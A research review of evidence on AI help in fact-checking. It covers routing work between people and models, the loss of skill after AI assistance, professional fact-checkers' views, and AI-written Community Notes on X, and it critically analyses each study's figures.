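In a second stage, 2,000 people tried several ways of dividing the work, with eight statements for each. The times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

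| Who decided | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with AI estimates | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI's estimates helped people when they had to make every decision. But nearly all the benefit came from letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. Also showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining statements added 0.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

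This doesn't show that a brief would be equally useless. Participants saw only a number, and on the statements that reached them it was usually between about 33% and 69%, which is uninformative by design. A good quotation can be informative even when the AI can't draw a conclusion from it, and Jain and colleagues' results with newer workers suggest that this sometimes happens.

### What a better model changes

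GPT-4o had no web access in this experiment, and current models are much more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They tested Sol on 5,000 of the statements and assumed people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
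| People decide everything, with AI estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still check about one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points over Sol alone, or about one extra correct verdict for every 40 human checks. Requiring people to make every decision would produce 34 more wrong verdicts per 1,000 statements than using Sol alone.

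Sol's accuracy is probably higher than the measured 86.4%. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that in 12 the dataset's answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion holds for all its apparent errors, Sol's real accuracy is around 95%. However, the test statements concern facts recorded in Wikipedia, and a claim about yesterday's speech may have much less evidence online. People who know that a model is usually right may also defer to it more than they did to GPT-4o.

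### Other tasks and other kinds of help

The gains from routing proved harder to repeat in later experiments. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 paid participants on questions that included factual searches, long texts, graduate-level science and signs of deception in AI behaviour. Routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain far too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and the people's vote right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. Routing helped slightly more on factual search questions, raising accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%.

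The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. The suggested answers didn't make people less accurate where the AI was wrong, though Xu and colleagues call the difference over-reliance. A more cautious interpretation is that people gained mostly by adopting right answers, which the AI could have supplied without them.

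A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer problem: people corrected far fewer of a model's errors when they saw its answers. The study collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions on varied subjects. Without help, a vote of three people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got wrong. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, that fell to 20.6%. Accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, so average accuracy barely changed.

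On factual search questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the candidate answers. The Sonnet model that wrote them had no web search, unlike the one that provided the comparison scores, so many of the answers were probably poor. The groups also took part in separate studies without confirmed random assignment, so some of the differences may come from who was in each group rather than the help they received.

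People could still improve accuracy, which would rise from 65.3% to 78.0% if someone could always tell whether to use Sonnet's answer or the unassisted vote. None of the routing methods came close to 78.0%, and on average they did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources. Shi and colleagues also found that errors overlapped less between people and a model than between two models. A second AI therefore can't fully replace a human check, even if it is just as accurate.

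Skilled people may also make better use of help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed teams with AI systems that were 30% to 80% accurate. The players gave their own answer first, then saw suggestions from two systems and chose a final answer. The teams did better than either the players or the AI alone. Players missed correct suggestions more often (3.9% of opportunities) than they gave up right answers for wrong ones (1.7%). In 5.5% of cases, the teams reached a right answer that neither the players nor the AI had started with. But the question writers tried to write questions that neither side could easily answer alone, which made teamwork unusually valuable.

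### Whether to give people briefs at all

The best approach depends on whether the machine's verdict can be used without human review. A platform that labels thousands of posts might accept unreviewed verdicts, and choosing which claims need a person would then matter more than choosing what that person sees. Briefs on claims the machine already judges well would mostly add cost, and people checking the remaining claims should see evidence rather than conclusions.

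A newsroom has to defend its reasons as well as its verdicts. If its staff have to make every decision, the useful comparison is between their accuracy with and without a brief, and by that measure AI help often improves accuracy. But the newsroom should also know how often the machine alone would have been right. If checkers who see the machine's verdicts score lower than the machine alone, their review is adding errors as well as catching them.

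Routing also needs a confidence score that works on the claims in question. Jain and colleagues' score worked on sentences from chatbot answers, but the scores in the later experiments were much less useful. A newsroom could test its own tool by having people check a random sample of the claims it rated confidently, before they see its verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 8 in 100 confident ratings were wrong, and people would have caught none of these errors if they had been sent only the sentences the machine was unsure about.

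## Accuracy and skill over weeks of use

Most experiments on briefs test people in a single session. Someone who judges more claims correctly with a brief may have learned how to check a claim or may have accepted the brief's answer, and the score that day is the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers have to test people later without a brief, using new claims because people may remember the answers to old ones. The result also depends on the comparison group. Trattner points out that people who practised with AI might later do better than people who didn't practise, but worse than people who spent the same time checking claims themselves.

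### The MIT Media Lab study

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for four weeks. They work mainly at the MIT Media Lab and presented the study at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. Participants judged whether news headlines paired with images were real or AI-generated. They did this in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each 40-minute session had three steps:

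1. They judged four pairs alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same four pairs with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again.
3. They judged four new pairs alone.

The chatbot was GPT-4o with web search, prompted to persuade people of the correct answer. Rani and colleagues had dropped six of their original 55 pairs because the system misjudged them, so the chatbot probably gave very little wrong advice.

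Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But on the new pairs in the third step, people were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, or about one more mistake for every six or seven pairs. The paper's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 24 points for this drop. Almost all of it came from lower accuracy on fake news.

This decline is measured from a week 0 test that people took just after their first conversations with the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a decline from before the study started. Accuracy in the first step, before people used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance.

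The first step measures lasting skill better than the third, because in weeks 2 and 4 people reached it after two weeks without the study's chatbot. Results from the third step may partly reflect how people behave minutes after the chatbot has done the work for them. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that people didn't learn to spot fakes, and weaker evidence that they lost skill they already had.

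### Other explanations for the decline

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group doing the same task without AI, so they can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. The project's code page, *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues), lists a script for comparing two conditions, but the paper reports only one condition.

The fakes may have been harder to spot in week 4. Rani and colleagues spread 49 pairs over the three sessions. If they divided them evenly, each session would have had about 16 pairs, only about half of them fake. Their analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between pairs. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could have produced much of the decline, which would also explain why accuracy on real news stayed the same.

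Boredom is another possible explanation. The third step came at the end of a long session. People were presumably tired in week 0 too, but they may have cared less by their third visit. They earned $8 a session regardless of how well they did.

Dropout is a less likely explanation for the decline. Of the 105 people who started, 28 left and Rani and colleagues excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis compares the remaining 67 people across all three sessions, so a change in who took the test can't have caused the decline. But dropout makes it less certain that the result applies to people who are less willing to finish a study.

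### What participants thought they had learned

Rani and colleagues also asked all 67 participants whether the AI had taught them to identify false information, and grouped them by how their answers changed between week 0 and week 4. The 14 people (21%) they called "Dependency Developers" moved from judging for themselves towards passively accepting what the chatbot told them. One wrote in week 4 that the chatbot had checked the stories "for me, so I was fairly passive in this process".

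The categories aren't very firm, since the paper also uses the same participant, with the same comments, as an example of the "Growing Skeptics", eight people who became more critical of the AI. Agreeing phrases in the conversations rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, which gives some independent support for growing passivity. However, these phrases include "yes" and "okay", which people also use to answer a question or move on.

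Another 18 people (27%) were sceptical at first but later said the AI had taught them something. Rani and colleagues write that these people felt they were improving while their performance fell. But the decline they cite is the average for all 67 participants, and they give no separate scores for the 18, who may have done better or worse than the rest.

Some of the 18 may also have learned something the test couldn't measure. One said they had learned to compare a story with many credible sources. According to the chatbot's prompt, users couldn't look anything up. If that was also true when they judged pairs alone, they couldn't have used this method. Still, another 12 people said throughout that they were learning from the AI, and average accuracy without it didn't improve, so some of these 30 people probably overestimated their progress.

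### Follow-ups with a comparison group

Two experiments by overlapping teams at the National University of Singapore included people who had no AI help. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) reported the first in *Althea*. They tested 961 people in the United States and invited them back about ten days later. One group used a chatbot that guided them through the evidence, another read a verdict with its sources, a third read unrelated news, and a fourth searched for evidence themselves.

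| Group | Accuracy in first session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later, without AI | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided through the evidence | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Written verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |

Both kinds of AI help raised accuracy by about 25 points on the day people used them. Ten days later, neither group did better on new claims than people who had only read the news, though neither did clearly worse. Their confidence had fallen back to about the news group's level, so there was no sign of lasting overconfidence.

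The people who searched for themselves did best, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Churina and colleagues recruited them later instead of assigning them at random, and more than half didn't return. This group still led after the researchers adjusted for dropout, but those adjustments can't make up for the missing randomisation. A 16-point lead after one session would also be surprising, since an hour of in-person media-literacy training in India had no measurable effect, according to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026).

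Churina and colleagues' results also show that accuracy can fall without any AI. When the news group judged the same claims again after ten days, its accuracy dropped from 58.2% to 49.3%. Without a comparison group, a similar drop among people who had used AI could look like lost skill.

In the second experiment, Jaidka and colleagues tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. They randomly assigned people to get links to sources, a written fact-check, a chatbot that asked questions before giving its verdict, or no help. Only the chatbot clearly improved accuracy on the day, and the improvement was small. A week later, none of the three kinds of help had left a lasting benefit.

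Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have made people worse at judging new claims. On their five-point accuracy score, the chatbot group was about 0.07 points ahead of the group without help in the first session. Over the following week, it lost 0.10 points relative to that group. The loss was only borderline significant (p = 0.09), and most of it could be the early lead wearing off. Some results for India and Singapore were stronger, but they depended on which claims the researchers compared.

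Both experiments included something close to a written brief, but people used it in only one session before the follow-up. Neither these experiments nor Trattner's eight-day follow-up recruited trained fact-checkers.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Better evidence that AI help can make people do worse once it is gone comes from mathematics. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 to a randomly chosen group of people solving fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the larger of two such experiments (585 people analyzed), people who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 77%. But the experiment took only about 15 minutes, so people may have lost motivation rather than skill.

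*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three rounds and reports that their skills eroded, but it bases this conclusion on how confident they said they were.

The nearest evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives several reasons to doubt that this shows lost skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly. Practice can also improve unaided work, and may have done so for the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment who stopped benefiting from quotations.

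### Guiding questions and direct answers

Danry told MIT News that AI systems that "tell" people the answer foster reliance, while those that "ask" questions are better at helping people learn. The MIT study is weak evidence for this because everyone used the same chatbot, and a language model classified the conversations afterwards. Rani and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to either a chatbot that asked questions or one that gave answers.

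People whose conversations included guiding questions were somewhat more accurate on fakes afterwards, with a correlation of 0.29 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversation. The chatbot tailored its replies to what people said, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Similarly, people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate before the conversation.

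The correlation of 0.29 is also only just significant (p = 0.047), and Rani and colleagues looked at 21 strategies, so it could easily be due to chance. Judging by the paper's counts, it is based on 48 cases, and only eight of them had no guiding questions. By contrast, people whose chatbot asked how confident they were did much worse afterwards, with a correlation of −0.42.

The two Singapore experiments did randomise this kind of comparison. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, people guided through the evidence scored 58.7% on new claims and people given a written verdict scored 60.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In Jaidka and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that asked questions produced no greater lasting benefit than the written fact-check.

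Results from mathematics are more encouraging. Trattner cites a trial in which unrestricted AI help made high-school students worse at later unaided work, while a version that tutored them largely avoided the harm. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had mostly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for those who never had AI. People chose how to use GPT-5, so this comparison isn't randomised. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

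Guidance may prevent some of the harm from direct answers, but none of these results shows that people learn more with guidance than by practising alone.

### When lost skill matters

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* raises the question of when people can safely leave a task to AI without learning to do it themselves. Few people worry that calculators have made them worse at long division, because a calculator is almost always available and almost always right. If fact-checkers will always have briefs, their unaided skill may matter less too.

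Suppose briefs are wrong for 100 of every 1,000 claims, and a checker catches half the errors. Her newsroom then publishes 50 wrong verdicts. The table shows what happens if she comes to rely on the briefs and catches fewer errors.

| | Wrong briefs per 1,000 claims | Share she catches | Wrong verdicts published |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| She loses skill | 100 | 30% | 70 |
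| She loses skill and briefs improve | 60 | 30% | 42 |
| She keeps her skill and briefs improve | 60 | 50% | 30 |

If the briefs improve enough, the newsroom publishes fewer errors than before, even though the fact-checker has become worse at catching them. Her loss of skill causes 12 extra wrong verdicts per 1,000 claims, but this would not be visible in the newsroom's error rate.

The comparison with a calculator fails because part of a fact-checker's job is to catch the brief's mistakes. Always having the brief doesn't help fact-checkers with the claims it gets wrong.

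It also matters which skill a fact-checker loses. The MIT participants judged headlines and images largely from what they could see and already knew. A professional who always traces an image to its source can manage without being good at that. But if she stops opening sources and comparing them with the brief, she will miss errors she could once have caught. None of these studies tested whether people catch fewer of an AI's mistakes after weeks of using it.

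## Use by professional and volunteer fact-checking organisations

No published controlled trial seems to have compared professional fact-checkers' accuracy and time on claims with and without a brief. The evidence on professionals comes mostly from interviews, from tests of the systems and from people who build them. There is more data on volunteers, because X publishes its Community Notes and their ratings, and AI systems now write many of the notes.

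Other newsroom tools have the same problem. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026) finds plenty of research on how journalists use AI but little on how to evaluate the tools. One reason may be the time that trials take. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, a simple trial would need about 900 checks with a brief and 900 without. At two hours per check, that would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

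### Whether results from paid workers carry over

Professional fact-checkers rate few of the claims they check as true, whereas about half the claims in most experiments are true. Wack and Warren cite a collection of 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations, which rated 8.0% of them true. The share rated true fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

This changes how far a checker should trust a machine's verdict. Suppose a machine is right about 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones:

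| Per 1,000 claims | Half are true | 8% are true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims the machine calls true | 450 | 72 |
| False claims the machine calls true | 50 | 92 |
| Share of its "true" verdicts that are right | 90% | 44% |
| Share of its "false" verdicts that are right | 90% | 99% |

In the second case, a professional should be suspicious whenever the AI labels a claim true. Someone who had learned to trust the AI on a balanced set of claims would accept too many of those labels.

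The share of true claims among all those a newsroom investigates is probably higher than 8%, since editors may drop a claim once it turns out to be true. The share also depends on the newsroom's purpose. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked in the same collection as true.

The paid workers and volunteers in Fan and colleagues' 2020 experiment were poor judges of difficulty, as they were equally accurate on claims they had called medium and hard. People who can't tell which claims are hard will struggle to decide when a brief is enough. Professionals may be better at judging difficulty, but the experiment didn't test them.

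Briefs probably improve accuracy less for professionals, since the student volunteers in 2020 gained less than the paid workers, and the practised raters at Google DeepMind stopped benefiting from quotations. It is harder to predict how often professionals would accept a brief's mistakes, because they know more about sources but also work to deadlines.

### RealTiCheck and seven professionals

The test of RealTiCheck, which searches mainstream news and counts the articles that support a claim, is one of the few to involve professional fact-checkers. Arya and colleagues hired seven of them for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's, using the evidence available at the time.

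How well they agreed depended on the threshold, the share of the evidence that must support a claim:

| Claims compared | Threshold | Result for supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | Precision of 0.88 |
| All | 25% | F1 of 0.83 |
| Those on which the professionals agreed unanimously | – | F1 of 0.87 |

At the 75% threshold, the professionals agreed with 88% of "supported" verdicts. The 25% threshold gave a better balance between endorsing false claims and missing true ones.

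The F1 of 0.83 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were supported. If a share *s* of them were, a system that called every claim supported would have a precision of *s* and a recall of 1, so its score would be:

F1 = 2*s* ÷ (1 + *s*)

A system that labelled every claim as supported would have an F1 score of 0.67 if half the claims were supported, and 0.83 if 71% were. RealTiCheck's score is therefore impressive if the claims were evenly mixed, but not if most were true. Professional fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts of false, so a score for the unsupported claims would be more useful to them.

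The higher score on unanimous claims suggests that some of the disagreement came from claims on which the professionals also disagreed with each other. Other differences probably result from RealTiCheck's design. If a claim is true but no mainstream outlet has reported it yet, RealTiCheck will find little support for it, while a professional could phone someone who knows.

Arya and colleagues judged RealTiCheck against the professionals' verdicts, so the test measured how often it agreed with them, not whether a professional who read its evidence would reach a better verdict or finish sooner. They could have tested this by showing the professionals the evidence for a random half of the claims and timing every check.

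### What professionals let language models do

*Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) is the largest recent interview study, covering 29 professionals from 28 organisations that together operate in 41 countries. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so they predate the current models.

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), a second paper from the same interviews, reports that these professionals used AI to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and find earlier checks of the same claim. Some organisations only typed questions into a chatbot, while others had built their own systems or offered the public a fact-checking chatbot.

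These uses cover much of what goes into a brief, but the professionals still reached the verdict themselves. One said, "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". Many also opposed publishing AI-written notes on social media without a person's approval.

An earlier study, *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations. The interviewees were already interested in using generative AI for quality control in editing and for spotting trends, but worried about its lack of transparency, their limited resources and unsettled policy. The 2025 group had similar worries, including cost and restricted access to models. Smaller organisations may therefore be using weaker tools than researchers test.

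The 2025 interviews also identify the errors that cause trouble:

- **Invented sources.** The checker has to search for a document before finding out that it doesn't exist.
- **Untraceable statements.** The checker can't tell where the model got a fact, so has to research it from scratch.
- **Varying answers.** The same model can answer the same question differently, which makes a check hard to repeat.
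- **Weakness in some languages and places.** A model may misread a claim because it doesn't know the local politics or idiom.

Live search has probably made invented citations less common, since current systems usually cite real pages. But they still sometimes cite pages that don't support the claim.

Interviews can't show how often these errors occur. People remember striking failures better than routine successes, and professionals have a reason to defend the part of the job that only they can do. But Bozkurt and colleagues found that many interviewees were willing to use AI, so their reservations don't come from a general dislike of it.

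The ten professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed for *Show Me the Work* wanted to be able to verify a machine's reasoning by following its steps, seeing the specific evidence behind each one, and knowing where the evidence was uncertain or missing. A list of links at the end of a brief doesn't meet this need, because the checker can't tell which source supports which statement. A quotation beside each statement would come closer. A confidence score doesn't help much either, because the checker can't tell from it what to look for next.

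### When a brief adds work

Mansi, Guci and colleagues (2025) interviewed journalists, editors, academics and fact-checkers in Albania, who described AI as helpful but unreliable. It sped up comparing sources, extracting metadata and summarising, but its output often needed extra verification, which sometimes increased the workload.

Suppose a brief contains 12 statements and saves a fact-checker 40 minutes of searching. She takes 2 minutes to compare each statement with its source. If a source doesn't support a statement, she spends another 15 minutes finding out whether the statement is true.

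| Share of statements without proper support | Time spent comparing | Time spent on unsupported statements | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 24 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 minutes lost |
| 5% | 24 minutes | 9 minutes | 7 minutes saved |
| 1% | 24 minutes | 2 minutes | 14 minutes saved |

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the statements in Google's AI Overviews were not properly supported. At that rate, a brief would slow down a fact-checker who compares its statements with their sources, even though most of the statements are supported. A fact-checker who skipped the comparison would save 40 minutes, so a newsroom that measured only speed would reward the less careful checker.

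The Albanian interviews also found that using AI carries a stigma in newsrooms, so people use it informally and don't disclose it. Editors then can't measure whether AI saves time, and a colleague reviewing a fact-check may not know which parts need a closer look.

Independent measurements of time saved in newsrooms are hard to find. Makers and users of these tools often say the tools save hours, but a fair estimate would have to subtract the time spent verifying the output.

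### Caulfield's case that manual checking is over

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, thinks the shift from manual to automated fact-checking has already happened. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he describes an AI agent that he tuned on a couple of hundred examples and then ran overnight on 82 new photos from X. By morning it had almost finished checking all of them without his help.

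One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox version would not come out until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It concluded that the scene was fabricated.

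Another photo showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a picture taken on a film set in Melbourne, in which Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. Someone had altered the outfit, but the truck and the white car in the background matched.

AI research is most useful in cases like these, where the evidence is hard to find but easy to confirm. Few people would think to look up the release date of the Xbox version, but anyone can check it in a minute once the agent has pointed it out. Many photos can also be checked against an original. Snopes and PolitiFact agreed on the facts about congressional pay but rated the claim differently, so no single piece of evidence could settle it.

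The agent also couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and its partners add to AI-generated images. Caulfield checked a couple of photos for it by hand, which took about 30 seconds.

Caulfield judged the results himself and calls them brilliant, but he gives no error rate and no comparison with a person working on the same photos. He writes that the work "requires human validation, but it saves hours". If a person took 10 minutes to open the links and confirm each check, all 82 checks would take nearly 14 hours. That could still be much faster than doing the research by hand, but most of the remaining work would be validation, which people tend to do less carefully when a machine is usually right.

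Caulfield and the professionals disagree less than his title suggests. He expects fact-checkers to thrive and predicts that all of them will be supervising batches of AI checks by mid-2027. The professionals also want people to supervise AI, but they differ with him mainly over how much of the research to hand over. His agent is more capable than the chatbots most of them were describing in 2025, and it links its findings to sources, which partly addresses their complaint about untraceable statements.

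Their concern about local context remains, because Caulfield's examples involve famous Americans and a Canadian pop star, who all have plenty written about them in English. A photo of a local politician in a country with few news archives would be a harder test.

### How AI drafts enter Community Notes

Volunteers on X already work with AI on a large scale. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The paper comes from the team that runs Community Notes, so its figures are self-reported.

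An AI writer receives lists of posts that users have flagged or questioned, for instance by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. Before it can publish drafts for rating, the writer has to pass automatic tests on 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough of them must address the post's claims without adding opinion, but no test checks whether a note is true.

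Human contributors then rate each draft, which is labelled as AI-written. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The same rule applies to notes written by people, so no single editor or AI approves a note.

The number of notes an AI writer can submit depends on its hit rate:

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes counted

If raters find 25 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no decision on the other 70, its hit rate is 20% (25 minus 5, out of 100). That is enough for it to submit the maximum of 500 notes a day. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 a day.

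The biggest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. It predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, uses two versions of Grok to research those posts and draft notes, and uses other models to reject weak drafts. It then deletes notes that get poor ratings, sometimes after only three. One of the two versions of Grok was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. This training could make it more accurate, but also better at sounding convincing, a risk that Zhu and colleagues raised about training on people's preferences.

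The share of Community Notes written by AI grew quickly. In November 2025, Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that one bot had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any person. Eight AI accounts were then writing between 5% and 10% of the notes that readers saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%.

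### Are the AI notes accurate?

Two outside analyses compare AI notes with human-written ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which AI wrote 31,464. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts.

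| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| **R Street Institute, all posts** | | |
| Shown to readers | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, among notes with a final decision | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from writing to decision | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| **Li and Bakker, same set of posts** | | |
| Shown to readers | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Critical ratings that called the note incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
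| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The two analyses disagree about whether X shows notes by AI or by people more often. In the R Street Institute's data, people and AI wrote about different posts, which could account for some of the AI notes' success. AI writers worked from lists of posts that users had already questioned, while people could write about anything, including cryptocurrency spam that attracts few raters.

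Li and Bakker's comparison removes most of that difference but adds one in timing. Their AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and a note with few ratings is less likely to appear. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). People who rated both kinds of note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time and favoured the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

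Raters seem to like AI notes a little better than human ones. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them biased or argumentative. They called the two kinds incorrect about equally often, but raters can miss errors, as readers of any brief can, so their ratings don't establish accuracy. A stronger test would have professionals check a random sample of both kinds without knowing which were written by AI. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined.

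The clearest weakness of AI notes is correcting posts that don't need it. R Street Institute describes a note that accurately explained where a meme character came from but didn't reflect that the post was a joke. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they class as misleading, so they can't submit one saying that a post is fine.

AI notes also depend on professional fact-checkers. In Li and Bakker's data, 3.9% of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. If newsrooms lose funding and publish fewer checks, AI writers will have less to cite.

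### Are they faster?

The R Street Institute found almost no difference in how long AI and human notes waited for a decision, and the small gap could be due to chance. But the wait is measured from submission, so it excludes writing time.

AI writers have probably become quicker to respond since Li and Bakker's test, which ended in January 2026. In June, when the Community Writer and another writer had both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it had deleted. It was using a longer list of posts, which required fewer signals from users for a post to be included, and a tenth of the posts on the list were added within nine minutes of publication.

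Letting people improve the AI's draft has so far been slower. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts. Revision made the notes more helpful on average, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary notes written by AI and 9.0% of those written by people over the same period.

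A shortage of raters seems to be a bigger problem for collaborative notes than bad writing. Half of the notes had five raters or fewer, while a note effectively needs ten to be shown. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The posts may also have been harder cases, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

Almost half of the volunteers' suggestions contained neither a link nor anything else that anyone could verify. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. About one suggestion in 20 was an objection to any use of AI in Community Notes.

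### What happens to the volunteers' own work

AI note writers save volunteers some writing but give them more notes to rate. The R Street Institute estimates that people spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, assuming 1.5 minutes per rating. About 6,900 of those hours were spent on ratings in which the rater called the note unnecessary.

It also estimates that AI notes replaced professional labour worth between $577,000 and $3.4 million, assuming that a person would have taken between 20 minutes and 2 hours to write each note. The estimate seems to count every AI note, although readers saw only 18% of them. For the 5,673 notes that readers did see, the same assumptions give about 1,900 to 11,300 hours of writing, which is much less than the time volunteers spent rating.

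Human-written notes also need rating, and they took about three times as much of volunteers' time as AI notes for each note that reached readers. Counting the ratings spent on notes that failed, each successful AI note required 304 ratings, or about 7.6 hours, while each successful human note required 908, or nearly 23 hours.

Whether AI is replacing volunteer writers depends on the period. The R Street Institute found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, and concluded that AI was supplementing their work without displacing it. But its data end in March 2026, before AI wrote most of the notes shown. Indicator argued in May that bots were replacing people.

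People now appear to write fewer of the notes readers see, although Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as an addition. In their data, the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025, just before AI writers joined, and September 2026, so there were 186 helpful notes for every 100 before. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as it had in June, people and all other AI writers together wrote about 89, and people alone wrote fewer than that, down from 100.

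AI may not have caused the whole decline. The number of people writing at least one note a month was between 30,000 and 40,000 in 2024, and Indicator reported that it had mostly fallen during 2025, before AI notes were common. The number writing in Japanese, however, grew by 8% that year.

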